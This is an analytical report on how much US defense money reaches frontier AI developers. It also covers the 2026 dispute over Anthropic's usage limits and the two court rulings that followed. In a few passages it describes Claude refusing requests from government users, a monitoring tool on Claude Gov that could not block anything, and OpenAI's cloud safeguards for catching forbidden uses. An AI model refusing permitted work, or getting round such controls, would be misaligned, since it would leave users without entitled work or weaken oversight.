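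Basic research is another exception. The mathematics of communication between agents could eventually help any company whose products use several agents at once. HigherGov's budget record *Defense Research Sciences* lists expMath and AI Forge as basic research. The Army has reduced its 2027 request for basic research and increased its request for applied research, an Army official told the Senate Armed Services Committee in May. The official said the Army planned to take advantage of heavy commercial investment in autonomy.

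Slotkin's description therefore fits frontier language models much better than AI in general. None of the published DARPA awards described above pays a frontier developer to train its next general model, and the sums are tiny compared with private investment. Secret programs could be different, but the chips and electricity needed for a large training run would be hard to hide in a research budget.

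Energy research may be the main way DARPA could help frontier training without paying for it. Its Mapping Machine Learning to Physics program studies how to balance a model's performance against the energy it uses. If this research led to a method that cut the electricity needed for a training run by 10 percent, a developer could train a slightly larger model for the same power bill, even if it had never received DARPA funding.

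## Defense money measured against frontier developers' budgets

The Pentagon's best-known agreements with frontier developers would cover hours or days of the companies' spending. Each of the four that CDAO signed in 2025 has a ceiling of $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year. The Pentagon has publicly obligated only about $2 million per company, so comparing budgets with the full ceiling assumes far more defense money than the public record shows.

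### Anthropic

Anthropic's costs are the best documented, because a company has to publish detailed accounts before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic published its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on October 26 and added its results for July to September a week later.

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute, according to Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. That is about $62 million a day, so the Pentagon's whole $200 million would have lasted just over three days. A year's share, set against the annual rate of spending, is tiny:

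$100 million ÷ (4 × $5.6 billion) = 0.4%

By the third quarter, defense money was even smaller relative to Anthropic's costs. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs for those three months at $9.863 billion, or $107 million a day. At that rate, $200 million would cover less than two days, and one year's share of it would be 0.25 percent of annual costs. The $2 million that the Pentagon has publicly committed would cover 27 minutes.

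These costs include running Claude for customers as well as developing new models. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on answering customers' requests, which puts training at about 60 percent of the total. If that share still holds, the full ceiling would cover about three days of training at the third-quarter rate.

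The agreement was larger relative to Anthropic's finances when the company signed it in July 2025. Anthropic's compute cost $7.33 billion that year and its revenue was almost $4.6 billion, according to Reuters' reporting on a draft of the prospectus, relayed in *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026). A payment of $100 million would have equaled 1.4 percent of the compute bill and 2.2 percent of revenue, enough that an executive could reasonably have wanted the customer.

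Since then, fairly ordinary events in Anthropic's business have involved sums larger than the Pentagon ceiling. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Anthropic also estimated that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). On nine months' revenue of $33.2 billion, even 5 percent is about $1.7 billion, or eight times the Pentagon ceiling.

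Anthropic earned $1.1 billion in interest in the first half of the year, which led Kedrosky (2026), in *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1*, to call it "a bank with a money-losing AI side gig". At that rate, it earned enough interest to match the $200 million ceiling every 33 days.

### OpenAI, xAI and Google

The other three developers don't publish an equivalent figure for compute, so each needs a different measure. OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). Its total costs, including staff, were therefore about $20.9 billion. SpaceX, which owns xAI, reports its AI business as a segment called "Super Intelligence". That segment had capital spending, which covers lasting assets such as chips and buildings, of $16.444 billion, according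 to *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (EconoTimes, 2026). For Google, the closest figure is the capital spending of its parent company, Alphabet, which Fortune put at up to $205 billion for 2026.

| Developer | Yardstick | Spending per day | $200 million lasts | $100 million as a share of a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Compute and infrastructure, third quarter | $107 million | 45 hours | 0.25% |
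| OpenAI | All adjusted costs, third quarter | $227 million | 21 hours | 0.12% |
| xAI | SpaceX's AI capital spending, third quarter | $179 million | 27 hours | 0.15% |
| Google | Alphabet's planned capital spending, 2026 | $562 million | 9 hours | 0.05% |

The table can't be used to rank the companies because the budget measures differ too much. If compute makes up only half of OpenAI's costs, the ceiling would pay for 42 hours of compute instead of 21. Comparing a yearly payment with capital spending also makes the payment look smaller than it is, since a chip bought this year will still work next year. If SpaceX's AI equipment lasts five years and only a fifth of a year's purchases counts as that year's cost, the $100 million rises to only 0.8 percent of that cost, even though this assumption favors the Pentagon.

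At third-quarter rates, $100 million a year would be about 0.15 percent of Anthropic's revenue, 0.25 percent of OpenAI's and 0.3 percent of the SpaceX AI segment's. The Anthropic and OpenAI figures aren't strictly comparable because Anthropic counts sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales.

Defense money is also small compared with the industry's total spending. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year and Microsoft about $170 billion. Meta planned up to $145 billion. With Alphabet, the total is about $740 billion. The four Pentagon ceilings total $800 million, or 0.1 percent of that, and would pay for nine and a half hours of that spending. The $8 million publicly obligated would pay for less than six minutes. Some of the $740 billion has nothing to do with AI, such as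 Amazon's warehouses, but excluding even half the total would only double these shares.

Frontier developers also pay each other far more than the Pentagon pays them. Anthropic rents computing capacity from xAI for a reported $1.25 billion a month (Smalera, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1*). One month's rent exceeds the most the Pentagon could pay all four developers under the 2025 agreements. If Anthropic paid that rate throughout the third quarter, its payments made up about half of the $7.56 billion in revenue that SpaceX's AI segment reported. Anthropic, which the Pentagon has excluded, may therefore be xAI's largest source of outside money.

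### Conflicting reports of Anthropic's cash and commitments

Press accounts of the prospectus differ by $9 billion on Anthropic's cash and short-term investments, which is 45 times the ceiling of the Pentagon agreement. Tully puts the total at $122 billion. Kedrosky counts $112 billion in cash and equivalents at the end of June plus $19 billion in short-term investments, for a total of $131 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also arrives at $131 billion. The higher figure is probably right, since two readers reached it separately and one of them listed the parts.

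A still higher figure, $146.6 billion, is for Anthropic's "liquidity" at the end of September. It includes a credit line, which is money the company can borrow, so it isn't a third estimate of the same cash.

Reports of the company's spending commitments vary even more:

| Amount | Reported by | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| At least $518 billion | Dina, September 29 | Infrastructure from six partners over a decade, in the draft |
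| $630 billion | Tully, October 27 | Seven contracts for computing services and equipment |
| About $800 billion | Mowshowitz, October 28 | Compute commitments, as he totals them |
| $895.4 billion | Nolan, November 2 | Anthropic's own total in the updated prospectus |

The last figure is the best one to use. It covers purchases and leases signed by the end of September and afterward, "substantially all" for compute and infrastructure, according to Anthropic's explanation quoted in Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). It excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

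Rijo describes the commitments as lasting about two decades. Spread evenly, $895.4 billion would be about $45 billion a year, and $100 million from the Pentagon would cover 0.2 percent of one year's spending. Actual spending won't be even. Using a different published total would make no practical difference to the comparison. Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud alone grew by $6.8 billion between the two versions of its prospectus, filed a week apart.

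### From revenue to added resources

To estimate how much of a $100 million payment would become extra resources for frontier AI, the additionality ratio can be split into these parts:

additionality = (margin after serving costs + outside capital attracted − staff and chips diverted) ÷ payment

The margin is the share of a payment left after the developer covers the cost of running the model for that customer. Epoch AI cites a margin of 40 percent for Anthropic in 2025. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, estimates about 44 percent for the second quarter of 2026. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) says Anthropic gave investors projections of roughly 50 percent in mid-2026 and 77 percent by 2028.

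Those figures cover all customers, and classified work probably earns less. A commercial data center can serve Japanese users while Americans sleep, but chips on an isolated military network can't switch to other customers when analysts go home. If a cloud company or the Pentagon supplies the chips, however, the developer doesn't bear the cost of idle chips.

In the following three hypothetical cases, the Pentagon pays a developer the full $100 million in a year. The margins come from the estimates for Anthropic, and the other amounts are assumptions.

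| Millions of dollars | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin after serving costs | 40 | 50 | 77 |
| Outside capital attracted | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Staff and chips diverted | −40 | −25 | −10 |
| **Added resources** | **0** | **25** | **267** |
| Additionality | 0 | 0.25 | 2.67 |
| Anthropic compute this would buy, third-quarter rate | None | Under 6 hours | 2.5 days |

The $25 million diverted in the middle case could consist of $10 million for 20 engineers, at the $500,000 each assumed earlier, and $15 million of chips that the developer would otherwise have used for training. The high case assumes that the contract brings in $200 million from investors who would otherwise have invested it outside AI, but even then, a year of payments would pay for two and a half days of compute.

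The high case is hard to believe for the largest developers, because they could already raise enormous sums without the Pentagon's endorsement. Anthropic raised $65 billion in one round in late May 2026, after the Pentagon had excluded the company from its newest classified agreements. In November OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Government contracts may reassure some investors, but Anthropic's May round alone was 325 times the whole Pentagon ceiling.

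The middle case may also be too generous. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic had raised $141 billion in total and had $131 billion of it left. A company with that much unspent money doesn't need $25 million from the Pentagon to start a training run. The payment would add to its bank balance or let it raise slightly less next time, so additionality would be close to zero.

Anthropic was shorter of chips than of money. In the third quarter it bought $5 billion of compute at short notice, even though the company wrote, in the passage Rijo quotes, that this "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under long contracts. If a developer in that position moves chips to a military network, it gains money it already has plenty of but loses computing power it can't easily replace. The deal could then slightly reduce the resources available for training.

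OpenAI is a better candidate for additionality because it loses so much, but a $50 million margin would cover only about ten hours of its adjusted operating losses in the third quarter. Anthropic may also need steady customers more in the future. It has promised to spend far more than it holds in cash, and Tully reports that it can't cancel 70 percent of the $630 billion in contracts he counted. Government revenue would help if private demand fell, but only if it were much larger than the amounts in the public agreements.

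### Revenue needed to pay for a tenth of compute

At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic's compute costs $39.5 billion a year, so a tenth is $3.95 billion. That is about 40 times a year's share of the Pentagon ceiling. And this assumes that the Pentagon's own use of the model costs nothing. To have $3.95 billion left after serving costs, a developer needs considerably more revenue:

revenue needed = $3.95 billion ÷ margin

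| Margin | Defense revenue needed per year | Multiple of $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | $9.9 billion | 99 |
| 50% | $7.9 billion | 79 |
| 77% | $5.1 billion | 51 |

For defense profits to cover a tenth of Anthropic's compute spending, the Pentagon would have to supply almost 12 percent of the company's revenue at its third-quarter rate, assuming a 50 percent margin. This estimate doesn't subtract the cost of any staff or chips diverted to defense work. Compute spending is also rising quickly. At the second-quarter rate, a tenth of it was $2.2 billion a year, so a defense business that covered that share in June would have covered less than 6 percent by September.

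### Secret contracts and resale

Classified spending is the most obvious reason to distrust a low estimate, especially since the public total already looks too small for OpenAI's work.

Revenue from a secret contract still goes into the developer's accounts, even though the contract may be missing from government databases. Anthropic's $17 billion of third-quarter revenue should include whatever intelligence agencies paid it. US accounting rules also require a public company to disclose when a single customer supplies 10 percent or more of its revenue, though the company doesn't have to name the customer. The rules treat the whole federal government as one customer. Government revenue large enough to pay for a tenth of Anthropic's compute would probably pass that threshold.

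Resale weakens this check because nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If an agency buys Claude through one of them, outsiders may see only a larger total from a cloud company. Anthropic's five biggest customers together supplied about 25 percent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $8.3 billion. A large government customer could be among them, but one paying $7.9 billion a year would have accounted for most of that $8.3 billion.

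Anthropic is also the wrong company to check for secret income, because it is excluded from defense work. OpenAI and xAI are more likely to have such income, and they disclose less. OpenAI has not published a prospectus, and EconoTimes notes that SpaceX didn't identify its AI customers' industries in its filing. OpenAI told investors it had about $50 billion in annualized revenue at the end of September. Another $1 billion a year from intelligence agencies would be 2 percent of that, and outsiders could not reliably detect it. At a 50 percent margin, it would cover 0.6 percent of OpenAI's costs.

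Secret payments could therefore be ten times the public ceiling without making defense money a large part of a developer's budget. One developer would need about 7 percent of the $115.5 billion that the administration requested for all US intelligence work in fiscal year 2026 to reach $7.9 billion. The same money also has to pay for satellites, staff and the interception of communications. Such a payment is possible, but it would be one of the largest intelligence programs.

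Unclassified resale can also obscure how much defense money reaches developers. In August 2025 the Army signed an agreement with Palantir that combined many existing contracts and is worth up to $10 billion over ten years. If the Army spent the full $1 billion a year and a tenth of it reached developers, as in the earlier example of a classified analysis system, they would receive a total of $100 million a year. If all of that went to one company, it would double the annual public ceiling but still cover less than a day of Anthropic's compute.

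### The Pentagon's autonomy budget

The Pentagon spends far more on AI and autonomous weapons than on language models. Its fiscal year 2026 request included $13.4 billion for autonomy, 134 times one year's share of an agreement with a frontier developer. Readers who see that total next to an announcement about ChatGPT could wrongly assume that much of it goes to the developers.

Most of the request was for vehicles, with about $9.4 billion for uncrewed aircraft and about $2.6 billion for vessels and ground vehicles. This money goes largely to companies that build drones, engines and sensors. A small drone may need software to recognize a truck when its radio link fails, but it can't carry the computers that run a frontier model, and its maker has no reason to pay OpenAI for one.

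Frontier developers have a better chance of winning work on software that coordinates many machines, such as OpenAI's part in the contest for voice-controlled swarms. The 2026 request included about $1.2 billion for software and for connecting systems across air, sea and land. If one developer won all of it, the revenue would equal 3 percent of Anthropic's annual compute spending, before serving costs. But other contractors would take most of the work, because connecting a drone to a ship's radar is mainly ordinary engineering.

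The objection could become stronger if these budgets keep growing. Paying for a tenth of Anthropic's compute at a 50 percent margin would take 59 percent of the 2026 autonomy request. If the 2027 budget were four times as large, the share would fall to 15 percent, which is still implausibly large for one supplier of language models, especially since Congress may approve less than the Pentagon requests. A steep rise in autonomy spending would also go mostly to more vehicles, unless the Pentagon changed what it was buying.

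### SpaceX's other defense business

xAI is harder to assess because its owner has large defense contracts that have nothing to do with Grok. In April 2025 the Space Force chose SpaceX for launches worth an expected $5.9 billion, with orders running through 2029. Reuters reported in 2024 that SpaceX also had a $1.8 billion contract, signed in 2021, to build spy satellites for the National Reconnaissance Office. Money moves freely inside a company, so profits from a military launch can pay for AI chips.

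The two contracts total $7.7 billion, enough to pay for about 43 days of SpaceX's capital spending on AI at the third-quarter rate. But SpaceX also has to build and launch the rockets and satellites. Assuming a 30 percent profit, it would make about $2.3 billion over several years, enough for 13 days of AI spending. SpaceX has other defense work, including satellite communications, but even several times this profit would not pay for a year of the AI buildout.

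As far as the public accounts show, defense also wasn't the source of the AI segment's recent growth. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, attributes the growth to computing leases, Grok, the acquisition of the coding company Cursor, and reported deals with Anthropic and Google.

The argument from SpaceX's history is more persuasive. Military and NASA contracts helped it become a successful launch company, and investors valued it at $1.77 trillion when it sold shares to the public in June 2026. Without those contracts, it might have had much less money to put into xAI, so they could be the largest indirect government contribution to any frontier developer. However, nobody can say how much of the valuation depends on them, and the government paid for rockets without expecting to support a language model. SpaceX's history is also weak evidence about the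 AI agreements, since another $100 million for Grok wouldn't repeat what early launch contracts did for a young rocket company.

### Smaller developers

Defense money could matter much more to a company that has trouble raising billions. Reflection, one of the eight companies in the Pentagon's May 2026 agreements, had raised $2 billion the previous October. An agreement like the ones from 2025 would have a ceiling of $200 million, a tenth of that round. If Reflection kept half of each payment after serving costs, $100 million a year would leave it $50 million, enough to pay 100 engineers $500,000 each. The same number of engineers would add less than 2% to Anthropic's staff, which was 5,300 in September 2026.

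The contract could also help a small company raise private money by giving evidence of demand to investors who may doubt that anyone will buy its model. An additionality of 3, as in the Northlight example, is therefore more believable for Reflection than for OpenAI. But Reflection raised its $2 billion before it joined the Pentagon's agreements.

Mistral, a French developer that raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, is in a similar financial position, but its natural customers are European governments, which want a non-American supplier. The company works with the French armed forces. A French contract might well bring Mistral money it would not otherwise have, but it would be little evidence of the effects of US defense spending.

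If the Pentagon wanted to increase competition, it could get more for its money from these companies than from the largest developers. If it paid ten of them $100 million a year each, some might train models they otherwise couldn't afford. The $1 billion total would buy only nine days of Anthropic's compute.

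## The dispute over permitted uses and Anthropic's exclusion

The Pentagon's payments are too small to give it much leverage over a large developer, but it can apply pressure in other ways. In early 2026 it demanded that Anthropic let the military use Claude for anything the law allows. Anthropic refused, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered every company that does business with the military to stop all commercial activity with Anthropic. The company feared that the government's measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Even a $2 billion loss would be 20 times the most its Pentagon agreement could have paid in a year.

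The threat was large because the military buys from so many companies. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose cloud marketplaces bring in nearly half of Anthropic's revenue, are all defense contractors. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's order to contractors, but businesses had to react before any judge ruled. More than 100 corporate customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the dispute, and several law firms suggested that contractors reconsider their ties to the company.

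### The any-lawful-use clause

A developer's usage policy normally prohibits some uses of its models. An any-lawful-use clause removes those prohibitions and lets the government use a model for any purpose the law permits. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth told the department to put such a clause in every contract for AI services.

The Pentagon had already asked Anthropic for one in the fall of 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions. By January its policy for Pentagon users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But it still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks a target without a person's decision.

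These limits matter only where they forbid something the law allows. Suppose an agency can legally buy phone location records. An analyst might look up a few suspects, but a model could combine the records of millions of people with their purchases and online posts. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that AI makes surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". He objected to autonomous weapons on more practical grounds, saying that Claude could not yet do the job reliably and that a mistake could be grave.

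### From negotiation to designation

Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, exchanged emails and draft contract language from December 2025 until early March. The emails stayed polite, but the argument also became public. Amodei wrote a long essay in January that called for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and he discussed them with the New York Times on February 12.

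On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk. This designation is a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers government systems, and it can bar the supplier from defense work. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense needs, to obtain Claude without Anthropic's limits. The two threats seem hard to justify together, because the first treats Claude as a danger and the second as indispensable.

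Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. In a social media post at 3:47 p.m. the next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. Hegseth posted his order to contractors a little over an hour later. Within days, agencies including the Treasury and State departments were cutting off Claude.

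Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. It relied on a four-page memo written the day before, in which Michael called Anthropic "hostile" and an unacceptable threat to national security. On March 4 Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote that they were "very close", but they never reached a deal.

The department's chief information officer then gave its offices 180 days, until September 1, to remove Anthropic's products. Some classified work still ran on Claude nine days after the deadline. By early October the department said it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

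### OpenAI's terms of February 27

OpenAI reached its agreement for classified networks on the day of Anthropic's deadline. It agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes", but announced three limits of its own. OpenAI published some of the contract language, which is narrower than those limits.

| Limit OpenAI announced | What the published contract language forbids | What it may leave open |
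|---|---|---|
| No mass domestic surveillance | Intentional surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data | Collection that the Pentagon considers unintentional |
| No directing of autonomous weapons | Independently directing them where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | Weapons for which no rule requires human control |
| No high-stakes automated decisions | Decisions that need a person's approval under the same rules | Decisions for which no rule requires approval |

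On March 2, after announcing the deal, OpenAI added the ban on surveillance with purchased data. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, could not use OpenAI's services under this agreement and would need a new one.

The Pentagon writes some of the rules that the contract refers to, so it could in principle loosen them. OpenAI responds that the contract refers to the laws and policies as they existed at signing. The published text only partly supports this, because it gives a date for the Pentagon directive that requires testing of autonomous weapons but not for the rules on human control. Unpublished parts of the contract could settle the question.

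OpenAI relies more heavily on technical limits. It runs its own safeguards and allows access only through the cloud, so the Pentagon can't install a model on a drone. The cloud rule makes an autonomous weapon harder to build, but a model in a data center could still choose a target and radio the coordinates to a drone, and OpenAI's safety software would have to catch that.

Anthropic had much less technical control over Claude on military systems. It could not see the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model after delivery. Claude Gov had a monitoring tool that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic couldn't read the scores and the tool couldn't block anything. The government did not dispute this evidence in the California case, which makes it more reliable than thezvi's account of Claude Gov classifiers that could block requests. On paper, OpenAI therefore kept more power to interrupt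 military work than Anthropic, which the Pentagon excluded for threatening to interrupt it. But OpenAI had agreed that the law, not the developer, would decide what the military may do.

OpenAI said it had asked the Pentagon to offer every developer the same terms. It also told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply-chain risk.

### The case for each side

The Pentagon has a good argument even if Anthropic isn't hostile. A warship's crew might use Claude to sort incoming missiles and aircraft and recommend which to shoot down first. As an attack speeds up, the crew might start approving the recommendations in batches, and then let the system fire by itself. At some point this becomes lethal autonomous warfare, and the officers need to know where that point is before the battle. If the contract is vague, they may have to ask Anthropic what it permits.

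Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic had proposed something close to this. By his account, its leaders said at a meeting on December 4, 2025, that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to a limit. In a conversation with a software vendor, an unnamed Anthropic executive had also questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei assured the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use, and the California court found no evidence that Anthropic had tried to stop it. A commander could still reasonably worry that Anthropic might object to the next operation.

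The America First Policy Institute, an ally of the administration, filed a brief in support of the government. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* summarizes the group's argument that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. In the group's view, a vendor that can withhold a critical technology or attach conditions to it creates a risk even if it never intends sabotage.

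These are strong reasons to buy from someone else, or from several companies at once. The slow removal of Claude shows how exposed the Pentagon would have been if Anthropic had stopped supplying it overnight. But these reasons do much less to justify banning Anthropic from unrelated business with contractors. The Pentagon could have solved the problem by ending the contract, since Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move to another vendor.

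Anthropic's best argument is that a developer knows how its own model fails. If Claude misidentified one object in a thousand, an analyst searching old photographs would hardly notice, but an autonomous weapon could kill someone with each error. The Pentagon could reply that it tests every model before using it and can decide for itself whether Claude is ready. That would be more convincing if it published the error rates from those tests.

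Anthropic's case is weaker on surveillance. It may be right that the law has fallen behind the technology, but its engineers have no special authority to say what the law should be, which is for Congress to decide. Still, a company doesn't need that authority to decline work it thinks is wrong, provided the customer can buy from another company, and Hegseth said that the Pentagon had many other vendors.

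### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and on March 9 the company challenged the designations in two courts. Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, heard the case under the older law. Congress had assigned challenges under the newer one, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

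| | California court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Other measures under challenge | Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors | None |
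| Result | Mostly for Anthropic, August 27, 2026 | For the Pentagon, 2–1, September 25, 2026 |

Lin ruled that the older law covers covert attacks, such as malicious code hidden in a component, and that a company openly arguing over contract terms is not an adversary. She also found that the Pentagon had broken its own procedures. An intelligence official should have assessed the risk, but Michael did it while negotiating with Anthropic. The records also did not show that Hegseth had considered any milder measure.

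The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) read the newer law much more broadly. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade group that had backed Anthropic, the majority took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging or controlling something and "deny" to mean declining to allow it, which made a supplier's motive irrelevant. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant to stop deceptive acts by "nefarious actors". Under the majority's definition, she wrote, any contractor willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon thinks unreasonable would count as a risk.

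The words "any person" give the majority some support, since Congress could have written "adversary" again, but Henderson's objection is hard to answer. Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and OpenAI's safety software is meant to stop forbidden uses. Both could count as manipulation on the majority's reading. The law requires an agency head to find that an exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure is reasonably available, but a court that defers heavily to the Pentagon may not check those findings closely.

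The two courts also focused on different stages of a model's development and use. The law firm Jones Walker notes that in April the D.C. judges asked whether Anthropic could affect its models "before or after" delivery. Lin emphasized that Anthropic could do nothing after delivery, while the D.C. majority emphasized the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude beforehand, which had blocked requests from government users more than once. In one known case, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial Claude instead of Claude Gov.

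The courts also split over the Constitution, so different wording can't explain the whole disagreement. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in part because Michael had complained in his memo of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The D.C. majority held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. Lin had stronger evidence of punishment, since her case included Trump's ban and the order to contractors. She also ruled that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the designation, while the majority thought that prompt notice and a chance to contest it afterward were enough.

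Lin blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The D.C. ruling still lets the Pentagon bar Claude from its own systems and contractors' work for it.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, listed the case as ongoing when it was updated on November 16. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to grant the request, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favored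 the executive branch. Three cases are a small sample, and a rehearing would not guarantee that Anthropic wins.

### The exclusion as a test of dependence

Anthropic predicted in court that it would lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients if all the measures against it took effect. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract had already replaced Claude with a competitor's model for non-defense work at the Food and Drug Administration.

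The company then raised $65 billion in May, and its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was about seven times its revenue for all of 2025. Anthropic maintains that the designation cost it billions of dollars in business. If it lost $3 billion in sales over those nine months, its revenue without the designation would have been about $36 billion instead of $33 billion, a difference of 8 percent. At a 50 percent margin, those sales would have yielded $1.5 billion, enough to pay for two weeks of compute at the third-quarter rate.

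This is good evidence that Anthropic didn't need the Pentagon's payments to keep training frontier models. It is much weaker evidence that the company could have survived everything the government threatened. Lin blocked the measures on March 26, less than a month after Trump and Hegseth announced them, and she wrote that Anthropic's results after that date had "little evidentiary value" for judging the harm. Amazon, Google and Microsoft never had to choose between Anthropic and the military. The D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the other designation, but that designation applied only to Pentagon work.

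The timing also makes the result harder to interpret. The Pentagon was still using Claude in September, so some defense revenue probably continued through most of the period. Demand for AI was also growing so fast that it could have hidden a large loss. Anthropic may even have gained some customers who admired its refusal. Its estimate of the damage came from a lawsuit in which it had to show serious harm, so it had good reason to choose a high number.

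Anthropic could afford to refuse because most of its growth came from elsewhere. A smaller developer that relied on defense contractors might have fared worse.

### What other developers could learn

Other developers may be able to avoid a similar fight by following OpenAI's approach of accepting the any-lawful-use clause and protecting some limits through existing law and control over how the model runs. OpenAI signed on the same day that Hegseth announced Anthropic's punishment, so it did not need to see that punishment to choose this approach. It did already know that Anthropic's refusal had given it a chance to win a major customer. Hegseth's January instruction applied to every AI contract, so the companies that joined the classified networks in May presumably accepted similar clauses, though their terms remain secret.

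Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may also become more careful about publicizing disputes with the Pentagon. Michael's memo gives them reason to, because it listed Anthropic's public statements among the things that had raised the company's risk level. The government told Lin that it would have reached the same conclusion if Anthropic had stayed silent, but she didn't believe it. If companies do become quieter, outsiders will have trouble noticing, because a developer can drop a limit in a private meeting without a lawsuit that would make the dispute public.

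Contractors that only use AI face a simpler choice. *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, a Law360 article by attorneys at Blank Rome, advises them to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. The D.C. ruling doesn't require this for work unrelated to the Pentagon, but a cautious company may find it easier to buy another AI model for all its work than to prove that Claude was never used on a military contract.

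Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions under the pressure of ordinary negotiations, before anyone threatened it. The ultimatum and the designation did not persuade it to drop the last two, and the Pentagon replaced it as a supplier.

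## Effects on frontier research other than money

The Pentagon's pressure on Anthropic also unsettled researchers at other companies. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed letters against unrestricted military use of their models, and a few resigned after their own employers agreed to such use. If enough researchers left over a defense deal, their departure could slow the developer more than the money speeds it up. Defense ties could also speed up research, for example by opening military land to data centers.

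This table ranks eight possible channels by the strength of the public evidence. "Argued only" means that a channel has a plausible mechanism, but no published evidence shows it has changed the pace of research.

| Rank | Channel | Likely effect on research | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Staff protests and departures | Slower at one company | Petitions, resignations and a union drive; some insiders partly blame low morale for a late model |
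| 2 | Data centers on military land | Faster, from 2027 at the earliest | Builders chosen for two Army sites |
| 3 | Engineers sent to military customers | Slightly slower | A contract that allows it and a report of about six people at the NSA |
| 4 | Reputation | Unclear | Funding rounds and app rankings that have other likely causes |
| 5 | National rivalry | Faster | Argued only |
| 6 | Secrecy | Slower | Argued only |
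| 7 | Help with protecting model weights | Mixed | Argued only |
| 8 | Army Reserve commissions for executives | Unclear | Argued only |

### Staff protests in 2018 and 2026

Google signed an agreement for classified networks in April 2026. According to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*, the agreement lets the Pentagon use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose" and commits Google to adjusting its safety filters at the government's request. Under the contract, Gemini should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human control, but legal experts doubt that Google could enforce this.

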